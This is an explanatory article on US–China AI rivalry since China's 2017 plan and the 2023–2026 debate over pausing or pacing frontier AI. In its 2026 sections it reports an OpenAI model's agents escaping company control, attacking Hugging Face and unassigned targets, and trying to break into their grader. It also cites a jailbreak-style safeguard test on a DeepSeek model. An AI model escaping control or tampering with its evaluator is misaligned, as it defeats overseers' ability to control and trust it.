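# AI competition between the United States and China since 2017, and the debate over slowing AI development

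## China's 2017 plan and the American fear of falling behind

Since 2017 the United States and China have competed for the lead in artificial intelligence (AI), the building of computer systems that do work which otherwise takes human intelligence. Both governments treat AI as a source of wealth and military power. Their rivalry also affects the debate over whether companies or governments should slow AI development so that work on its dangers can keep up. People who propose slowing down are usually told that if the United States does so alone, China will carry on and pass it. Much of the American version of this "overtaking argument" comes from a Chinese planning document and a few months of alarm about it.

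### The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the plan on 20 July 2017. Four specialists on Chinese technology policy published an English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by 1 August. In the opening pages, the State Council wrote that AI had become "a new focus of international competition", that developed countries were making it part of their national strategies, and that China had to take the initiative and build a "first-mover advantage". The plan then set goals for three dates, each with targets in renminbi (the Chinese currency, also called yuan) for the size of the industry.

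| By | Goal for AI in China | Core AI industry | Related industries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Technology and applications in step with advanced levels elsewhere | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels; China the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion |

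These sums are targets for the size of the industry, not a state budget. One trillion renminbi was worth about $150 billion at the time. By this measure, China is well ahead of schedule. *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, puts the core industry at three times the 2025 target and above the 2030 target. However, the figure comes from China's industry minister, and an industry's size is a poor guide to who has the best technology.

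The State Council was frank about the state of China's technology. It wrote that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, as well as in equipment, materials and software. It added that Chinese laboratories and companies had little influence abroad and that the supply of top researchers fell far short of demand. It also listed China's strengths: second place in the world for papers and patents, a world lead in voice and image recognition, masses of data and a huge home market. The gaps in chips and algorithms have lasted. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reports that an industry ministry official, speaking at a conference in Beijing in December 2026, repeated the 1.2 trillion yuan figure and promised to keep pushing for breakthroughs in high-end chips and underlying algorithms.

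The plan also discusses risk at length. The State Council expected AI to disrupt employment, threaten privacy and cause trouble in international relations, and it wanted development to stay "safe, reliable, and controllable". China was to have its first AI laws, ethical norms and means of assessing AI security by 2025, and a fuller set by 2030. Officials were to study civil and criminal responsibility for what AI applications do, write a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and supervise algorithms from design to use. Abroad, China would participate actively in the global governance of AI, deepen cooperation on laws and international rules, and study shared problems such as safety supervision and what the translators render as "robot alienation". None of these measures required slower development. The legal passages appear under a heading about laws and norms that "promote the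 development of AI", and the State Council seems to have seen regulation mainly as a condition of growth. In another section, it ordered closer exchange between universities, companies and the defence industry so that civilian AI would pass quickly into military command, simulation and equipment.

In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), published alongside the translation, the translators disagreed somewhat about how to read the document. Rogier Creemers, of the Leiden Asia Centre, thought it read like a wish list, unlike the American Moon programme, which had a single clear aim. He thought some phrases were there only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. He still took the plan seriously, because officials had spent real political capital on it and money would follow. But he thought foreigners were wrong to see it only as a ploy for world domination,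 since Chinese leaders also had problems at home in mind, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country, traffic in the big cities and unaccountable civil servants.

Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the influence of the Ministry of Science and Technology in the plan. The ministry was losing power and had tied AI to nearly every other programme it ran. They thought China would probably be among the leaders in several AI applications by 2030 whatever the planners did, because private companies held the data and could pay for the talent. They also doubted that one nation could lead in AI generally, since a system that excels at Chinese speech isn't necessarily good at other languages. That argument is weaker now that a single general-purpose model can work in many languages and fields. The fourth translator, Elsa Kania, took the plan's ambitions more seriously than the others did and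 believed China might surpass the United States.

### Schmidt, Work and Allen

Some Americans were worried before the plan came out. The Week's *Will China own the future of AI?* discussed a New York Times report from the spring of 2017 that described China as perhaps "only a step behind the United States". When the plan appeared, Axios covered it under the headline *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017).

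In November 2017 Eric Schmidt expressed the worry in terms that others repeated. Schmidt was chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and headed the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outsiders who advise the Pentagon. He spoke at a conference at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said he had read the Chinese strategy and that it was pretty simple. China would have caught up by 2020, by 2025 "they will be better than us", and by 2030 it would dominate the AI industries.

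The first part of Schmidt's statement is a fair paraphrase. The middle part is wrong. For 2025 the State Council hoped that "some technologies and applications" would reach a world-leading level, and it believed that China already led the world in voice and image recognition in 2017. The 2025 goal was therefore a broader version of what the State Council thought China had already achieved. Schmidt had in effect moved the date for overall leadership five years earlier. The last part is a stretch, since a country can be the world's main centre of innovation without dominating the world's industry, though the State Council did write of "occupying the commanding heights".

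Schmidt's own forecast was more careful than his summary. When a questioner asked how likely the United States was to remain dominant in five years, he gave no probability. He assumed that the American lead would last through those five years, but that China would catch up "extremely quickly" and the two might possibly be level at the end. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence ‘Sputnik Moment’ Is Now*, published the same day, reported that he expected China to draw level in about five years and then pass the United States extremely quickly, but in the transcript "extremely quickly" describes China catching up.

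Schmidt compared the situation to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957 that shocked the United States into founding NASA. "This is that moment", he said, and he did not mind whether fear or a wish to lead drove the response. He wanted a national strategy, more money for basic research and easier immigration for scientists. Earlier in the talk he had called AI "still essentially magic", because the people who build it could not explain some of its failures or exactly how it learns. Remarks like this later became a standard reason for caution, but Schmidt used it to explain why the few people who understood the technology were paid so much.

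Robert Work was in the audience. As deputy secretary of defence he had created the Third Offset Strategy, a programme to keep the American military edge through AI and autonomous systems. Work told Breaking Defense that the speech reminded him of Nikita Khrushchev banging a shoe at the United Nations, and proposed that the government pay for the education of promising AI students, who would then serve in a reserve corps. Asked whether the country would make such an effort without a shock like Sputnik, he answered, "If we wait for the Sputnik moment, we will be too far behind". Later that month he told CNN (2017) that he considered the Chinese plan itself a "Sputnik moment" and the American response not nearly good enough. He was presenting a study of federal spending on AI, made with the data firm Govini, which argued that the American military must either lead the coming revolution or fall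 victim to it. CNN also cited Vladimir Putin's remark to Russian students in September that whoever took the lead in AI would rule.

Figures, like dates, changed as people repeated them. Work said that the Chinese expected AI to raise their economic growth by 26 percent by 2030. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), a CNAS report published that November, cites what appears to be the same number, but as a forecast by the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers of how much AI would add to China's GDP.

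A month after the speech, Gregory Allen, an adjunct fellow at CNAS, wrote *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* for the Council on Foreign Relations. He repeated the slip about 2025. Allen argued that China was close behind the United States and gaining. He wrote that Chinese programmers routinely won international machine-learning contests, and that the search company Baidu had a speech recognition system with better-than-human performance a year before any Western firm. China had not announced a total for its AI spending, so he pointed to its 2014 semiconductor plan, which eventually received $150 billion over ten years. He added that companies' results would reach the army through joint laboratories. He concluded that Chinese dominance of AI and its military uses was "not only credible but likely" unless American policy changed massively.

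The evidence shows that China was a close rival and advancing quickly, roughly as Schmidt had forecast, but it does not show that China would become dominant. For that to happen, American progress would also have had to falter, and Allen's only evidence of this concerned the federal government. American companies were paying for most of the work, and Schmidt had said in November that private money was funding an "explosion in opportunity".

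Other readers in Washington were calmer. Kania reported that China still trailed in cutting-edge research and was short of skilled people, though she advised the Pentagon to treat the Chinese military as a true peer. She also urged the government to look for ways to keep competition in military AI from becoming destabilising. Chinese assessments could be sober too. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* quotes the Wuzhen Institute, a think tank with government ties, as finding that China lagged the United States on most indicators. In *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, Metz (2018) likened the plan to the Apollo programme and found that American technologists took it as a direct challenge. He also observed that it was remarkably similar to reports the Obama administration had issued in 2016, which the United States had not carried through.

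### What AlphaGo meant in the two countries

Schmidt and Allen both spoke of AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go. It was developed by DeepMind, a British company that Google had bought in 2014. Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the known universe, so no computer can search them all. AlphaGo relied on neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions fitted to examples. One kind picked promising moves, and another estimated which player a given position favored. The networks learned first from games played by human experts and then from games against themselves.

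In March 2016, Google's AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol four games to one. Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing investor and former AI researcher in the United States, wrote in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that more than 280 million people in China watched, while most Americans barely noticed. In May 2017, the program beat Ke Jie, a Chinese teenager and the best player in the world, in all three games of a match in Wuzhen. The authorities had forbidden websites to stream the match live. Kania (2017) suggests in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that the match may have been sensitive because of Google's name, since the company had left the Chinese market in 2010 over censorship and spying.

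AlphaGo's victories, which Lee called China's Sputnik moment, probably hastened and enlarged an AI effort that was already under way in China. Two professors who advised the Chinese government on AI told The New York Times that the games had spurred politicians to invest, according to CNAS (2017). The 2016 match probably had more effect than Ke Jie's defeat in Wuzhen in 2017, which came too late to explain much. The State Council completed its plan on 8 July and published it less than two months after that defeat, but Chinese ministries had been planning for AI well before then. A three-year action plan dates from May 2016, and a 2015 industrial strategy already covered robots and intelligent manufacturing.

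The Chinese military took a special interest in AlphaGo. Its thinkers usually study other countries' wars, but Kania noted in June 2017 that they were now studying a game. After AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, they held high-level seminars on the program. Go rewards patience, position and judgement of the whole board, and a machine that had mastered it might one day help commanders make decisions, or make them faster than commanders could. Some of these officers foresaw battles too fast for humans to follow, in which requiring a person to approve each step would be a liability.

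Schmidt had gone to Wuzhen with the Google party and was struck that all of China's top computer scientists had turned up. He concluded that the country would use the technology for commerce and for war. Allen applied the Sputnik comparison to China instead. Americans had learned from Sputnik that rocketry was critical and that they were behind in it. The Chinese learned the same about AI from AlphaGo, he argued, while the Americans, who were ahead, had received no such lesson. The Sputnik comparison therefore referred to two different shocks, a Western machine's victory over Chinese players and the Chinese government's plan to overtake the West. People in either country could regard their own effort as a response to the other's.

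### Research budgets and visas

The alarm was also about American policy. In May 2017, the month of the Wuzhen match, the Trump administration sent Congress a budget request that cut research funding. It requested $6.653 billion for the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of American academic science. This was 11 percent less than Congress had approved for 2017 and would have been the lowest amount since 2002 after adjusting for inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The President’s FY2018 Budget Request for the National Science Foundation*.

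Allen cited a 10 percent cut to the foundation's "already meagre" AI budget. The figure matches a line in the National Science Foundation's budget chapter for computer science, *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, where funding for the division for intelligent systems falls from $194.80 million in 2016 to a requested $174.75 million. Every other division in the chapter loses the same 10.3 percent, so the administration had not singled out AI for a cut, but it also had not given AI priority in the months when Beijing was doing so. The cut was only a request to Congress, which decides the budget.

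Schmidt also complained about immigration policy. He said that some of the best computer scientists came from countries whose citizens the United States would not admit, such as Iran, and that he wanted to hire them at Google. A presidential order of September 2017 aimed to bar most travellers from Iran and several other countries, though judges had so far blocked it. China was not on the list, but a questioner at the CNAS conference believed that Chinese students were starting to choose other countries because of the climate in the United States. China's State Council, meanwhile, had ordered special channels for recruiting scientists from abroad. The plan was useful evidence for Schmidt and Allen in an argument with their own government about science funding and visas, which may be one reason they gave it the most ambitious reading.

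### From alarm to argument

These men wanted the United States to move faster on AI, and none of them was responding to a proposal to slow down. People began to cite the same fear as an objection to caution only as AI grew more general and powerful. The debate over that objection uses a few terms that were not common in 2017.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer writes. Training sets the values of the model's many internal numbers. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. AlphaGo could play only Go, whereas a frontier model of 2026 can write, program and do research mathematics. Training and running such models takes computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips, so the State Council's remark about high-end chips matters more now than it did in 2017. Superintelligence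 means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual work.

A pause is a halt to the training of more capable models for some period. Pacing means that developers deliberately slow the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. The AI company Anthropic referred to both in June 2026 when it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The term pacing comes from "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed, according to Fortune (2026). They wanted Washington to back an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

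They addressed a government and spoke of an international effort because, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes, no laboratory can slow down alone without losing ground to its competitors. The overtaking argument applies the same reasoning to countries. It opposes unilateral restraint, which means limiting one's own AI development without a matching commitment from rivals, and it depends on four premises.

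1. The rival seeks the same capability.
2. The rival is close behind.
3. The rival would keep advancing if the leader slowed.
4. A lead for the rival would be worse than the harm that caution prevents.

The argument depends on all of these premises. The first is about China's aims. The 2017 plan supports it for AI in the broad sense used at the time, which ranged from speech recognition to smart factories. The plan also mentions research on human-machine systems that would match or exceed human intelligence, but wanting to lead in AI does not by itself mean racing to build superintelligence. The second premise is about the size of the gap between the two countries, which has to be measured because it determines how much the United States can safely slow down. If China were nine months behind and kept its pace, the United States would still lead after a six-month halt but not after a year-long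 one.

The third premise is a claim about cause and effect. A follower who learns from the leader's published ideas and finished products may slow down when the leader does, so the third premise can be false even if the second is true. The fourth compares the danger of a Chinese lead with the harm that slowing down might prevent. On the danger of a Chinese lead, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that AI will soon be powerful enough for governments to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and to alter the balance of power among nations. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the newsletter ChinAI, disputed seven of the paper's assumptions in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, beginning with the idea that transformative AI is two years away. People disagree just as widely about how much harm slowing down might prevent. Official documents can provide evidence for or against the first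 premise, and tests of models for or against the second, but neither can settle the fourth.

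## The dispute over slowing down, 2023 to 2026

### The six-month pause and the superintelligence statement

The overtaking argument became a standard objection to caution in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The signatories wanted the laboratories to use the pause to agree on safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause voluntarily.

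Eric Schmidt, who had warned about China's plan in 2017, told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed a six-month pause because it would "simply benefit China". He preferred that companies agree on guardrails. The investor Marc Andreessen went further in an essay against safety regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him as writing that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China, rather than the West, would win global dominance.

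The signatories had asked for a pause that included all key actors and that outsiders could verify, not for unilateral restraint. But they had no plan for getting Chinese laboratories to join, so it was fair for Schmidt to judge the proposal by what would probably have happened.

Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, later raised an objection unrelated to China. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the time well. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so they offered little to people working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He compared doing alignment research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk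 launched his own AI company in July 2023.

In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. They ranged from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. They did not say who would enforce the ban, or what a country should do if its rival ignored it. Schmidt's objection therefore applied again, but more narrowly. A country that obeyed the ban could still have built AI for medicine, industry or the army. It would have fallen behind only in developing superintelligence, and only if its rival was developing it.

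### Anthropic's "2028" and Ding's objections

Amodei used the overtaking argument until well into 2026. According to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026), Amodei called AI an existential risk in January but thought it fundamentally impossible to slow or stop, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. In May his company published *2028*, which combined the fear of being overtaken with an argument about safety.

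Anthropic estimated that the best American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. It believed that the United States could extend this lead to 12 to 24 months if it closed loopholes in its export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). The company then described two versions of 2028. In one, China gets each major new capability a year or two after the United States. In the other, the two countries are nearly even, Chinese models are cheap and used around the world, and Beijing has automated much of its censorship and surveillance.

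The safety argument concerns the second version. Anthropic argued that if Chinese laboratories were close behind, American companies would feel pressed to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also thought Chinese laboratories were less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation as of 2025. When an American government centre tested models using a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic expected safety talks with China to go best when the American lead was large.

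Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes the newsletter ChinAI, called all this dogma. He doubted that transformative AI would arrive by 2028, and he disputed the claim that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". He had studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, and then mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also denied that China would put AI to use faster, noting that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. He thought the choice between democratic and authoritarian AI was false, since some American products already run on Chinese models. On safety, he was not convinced that a large American lead produces safer outcomes, and he warned that tighter chip controls would make cooperation with China harder.

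Later events have weakened Ding's objection about timing the most. By September Amodei was reporting that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, because AI was helping to build its successors. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was more guarded. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but were less sure how much this would speed up improvements in AI's capabilities. The objection about slow adoption is stronger, because armies and companies need time to reorganise however good the models are. It is weakest when applied to hacking. In one month with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the Firefox browser's developers fixed more security bugs than in the whole of 2025, and a government that got such a model first could use it to attack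 just as quickly. Ding answered that the same exercise had shown many of the browser's systems to be fairly well defended already, and he was not convinced that AI would help attackers more than defenders.

### The employees' statement of July 2026

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of frontier AI labs, appeared on 28 July, about a week after the public learned that an OpenAI model had escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories wanted American support for an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, but they did not say what the tools should be, what would justify using them, or whether China had to take part. The number of signatories later rose to 1,324, according to Willison. The full text is in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

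The signatories accepted much of the overtaking argument. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Unlike Schmidt, who took that pressure as a reason not to slow, they took it as a reason to prepare a way of slowing together. Leo Gao of OpenAI put it most bluntly, writing that since nobody would stop unilaterally, "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with.

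Signing demanded little, and the signatories were a small share of the industry. By one tally, they made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of the staff at Google and its laboratory DeepMind. But they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Fortune that such agreement in an industry with bitter rivalries was a warning.

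Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was glad of the statement but thought it mealy-mouthed. The institute, a nonprofit, expects superintelligence to destroy humanity if people build it. Soares would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's wording but thought many fewer people would have signed a statement that included the word "stop".

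### Amodei's essay and the answers to it

On 12 September Amodei changed his position. In the essay that contains his remark about bacteria, he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had given them and tried to break into the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

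His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, because agreements among competitors can break antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

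*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the essay as saying that democracies can slow down only by the amount of American companies' lead over China. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expected Chinese projects either to run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent or, if they escaped those, to give China the power to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wanted tighter chip controls, better protection against model theft and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

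He proposed four levels of ambition for talks with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the American and Soviet treaties that capped nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objected that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

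The other company heads answered within a day or so. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right," but committed himself to nothing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also came out in favour (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days before the essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan.

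The government refused to slow AI development. Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep the American lead, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He added that guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were raising the subject. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, ruled out a moratorium because "China will overlap us". He said "we will lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate AI, and he wanted companies to take the lead on safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was less dismissive of the danger and wanted laboratories to answer for what they made, but he put staying ahead of China first. The New Indian Express quotes him as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

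In a post that appears in The Tribune's *WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!*, Trump wrote that the United States was leading every other country "by a lot". This weakens his own side's argument that slowing down would let a rival overtake the United States, since that argument depends on the rival being close behind. If the American lead really is large, the United States can slow down somewhat and still be ahead.

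Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest in the other direction, introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban on precursor traits would criminalise AI that already exists. Congress has not passed the bill.

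In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He still considered stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and still wanted both talks with China and firm export controls.

### Four positions

The participants differ mainly in how much they would let American restraint depend on China.

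| Position | What the United States would do | Who comes closest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead first, regulate lightly | Build as fast as possible and leave safety mostly to companies and existing law | Trump, Johnson |
| Keep a lead and spend part of it | Widen the lead, then slow by no more than its length | Amodei |
| Slow only together | Slow when China does, under terms that each can check | Some signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" |
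| Stop even if alone | Halt work on superintelligence whatever China does | Sanders and Casar, through their bill |

People who want the United States to lead first don't necessarily think AI is harmless. Their best case came from David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, who told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them. Unlike Sacks, they can see those models. They also face lawsuits if a product enables a serious cyberattack, so they have a reason to be careful even without a new law. A law would bind every developer because of a danger that legislators can't yet measure, and the whole country would suffer if it lost to China. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that AI would drive economic growth, innovation and military affairs. Some officials also doubt that superintelligence is near. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White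 House, called the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction". If he is right, the two countries are mainly competing over whose chips and software the world uses, and a delay would lose American companies customers.

Sacks left out competition among American companies. A company that slows alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and companies that agree to slow together risk prosecution. His advice works for a danger that threatens mainly the company itself. Lawsuits are also no use against a harm too large for any company to pay for.

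Amodei's middle position starts from the same competition. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the two countries were neck and neck, there would be "basically nothing preventing both sides" from pushing on, because the economic and military value would be so great. A country with a lead can stop to test a model without losing its place. This argument doesn't depend on trusting Beijing, and the lead gives the United States something to bargain with. Fist and Khan support a more tentative version of this position. They would extend the lead to gain time, and would shift companies' effort away from the riskiest research only once AI passed thresholds set in advance. They are not certain that even this would do more good than harm.

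Amodei wants a lead of a year or two, but in May his company, Anthropic, put the existing lead at several months. The difference has to come from export controls and from stopping distillation. Anthropic hoped for the longer lead by 2028, but Amodei dated the danger of a rogue swarm to 2027, so the lead might come too late. It is also unclear whether companies would use a lead to slow down. Mowshowitz, who supports pacing, doubts that people will often be willing to use all of it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he added that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to stay in front so that it can set an example. A very large lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed that American companies were about to pull away for good.

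The United States would avoid most of this if it slowed only when China did. If both countries slow at the same rate, neither gains on the other, and the length of the slowdown can depend on how long the safety work takes instead of on the American lead. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, feared that no nation would win a race to the bottom. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to start by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and thinks Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" as leverage for a mutual deal. The drawback is that either country can prevent the slowdown by refusing to take part. If they never agree, or can't check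 each other's data centres, the race continues at full speed even if both governments think it reckless.

Hardly anyone prominent argues explicitly for stopping alone. The bill comes close because it would bind American companies whatever China did, but Sanders has also called for international cooperation. There is still a serious case for stopping alone. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and the harm is much the same whichever country builds it. If the leading country stops, the most dangerous system arrives later, because the follower has further to go and less to copy. The follower may also slow down once nobody is threatening to beat it. Soares, who did not himself call for stopping alone, wrote that some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 percent and others above 90 percent, and that if experts disagreed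 this way about the safety of a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

The case rests on how dangerous superintelligence is. Amodei accepts the logic, since he wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he thinks it can be. If a careful developer could build it safely and a careless one could not, a halt by the more careful country makes things worse unless it delays the other country long enough for somebody to work out how to make AI safe. Researchers can try to calculate how long that delay would be.

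### Who gains from the argument

American companies have often cited competition with China when seeking government money or opposing regulation. According to Transformer, Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do.) One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir cited China in urging the Pentagon to spend more on AI. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful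 models in 2024, Andreessen's firm funded a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal.

People who want to slow down are also accused of acting out of self-interest. Sacks told them to stop pretending that their motive was "purely altruistic". Critics also pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that established companies often profit from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. According to Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, Trump asked why AI bosses would ever want regulation and treated their request as a reason for suspicion. However, Altman told Fortune that he would delay OpenAI's own share sale until at least 2027 because of safety concerns,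 which is some evidence that he wasn't using safety to attract investors.

Whether companies such as Palantir profit from competition with China has no bearing on whether China is close behind or would continue if the United States stopped. A speaker's motive matters when a claim rests on little except their word, as with Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese crash programme and many statements about models that a company has not released. Outside evaluators with real access to unreleased models would make those statements easier to check, whatever the company's reasons for inviting them.

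The commercial record does show that rivalry with China is a poor guide to which policy to choose. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese model makers, cites the rivalry to argue for tighter chip controls. Nvidia, which sells chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both argue from the need to beat China, and each favours the policy that suits its business. Transformer has an interest too, because its main funder also paid for think tanks that helped to shape the controls and has close links with Anthropic. But the article criticises the worldview behind those controls, so the funding gives little reason to discount the article.

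Chinese commentators see less difference between the American sides. A few days after Amodei's essay, Qi (2026) collected several experts' views in the state-run Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies wanted everyone else to slow down because Chinese models were improving fast, and predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the talk of runaway AI a story that capital uses to protect its interests. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, warned against fear-mongering and "vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development.

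The charge of containment is largely fair as a description of Amodei's plan. He wants China to have fewer chips and to stay behind, and he told CBS News that he holds "a hawkish position on China", as Shultz (2026) noted with some scorn in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. The charge is much weaker as an explanation of why Americans worry about AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face regardless of anyone's views on China, and the employees who signed in July asked for an international effort and did not mention chips. Qi's experts also read both the calls to slow down and the refusals as attempts to hold China back, so no American position could prove them wrong.

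The charge can still do damage, because Chinese officials may believe it. An American offer to slow down that comes with tighter chip controls looks to Beijing like a request that China stay behind. American talk of winning also hurts Chinese people who favour caution. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance, came out during an AI conference in Shanghai. At the conference, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, heard a Chinese participant complain that this opening line had made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails.

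## What official documents show about each government's aims

In the opening line of the Action Plan, Washington describes AI as a race without specifying what it is racing towards. Chinese plans are similarly unclear about Beijing's goal. The overtaking argument depends on both countries seeking the same capability, so it matters whether that means AI in general, frontier models or superintelligence. The strategies both governments have published and funded since 2017, and the rules they have written in some cases, give a partial answer.

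### American strategy since 2019

In February 2019 Trump signed an executive order titled "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He offered no new money but told federal agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets, open more government data and computing power to researchers, and help train workers.

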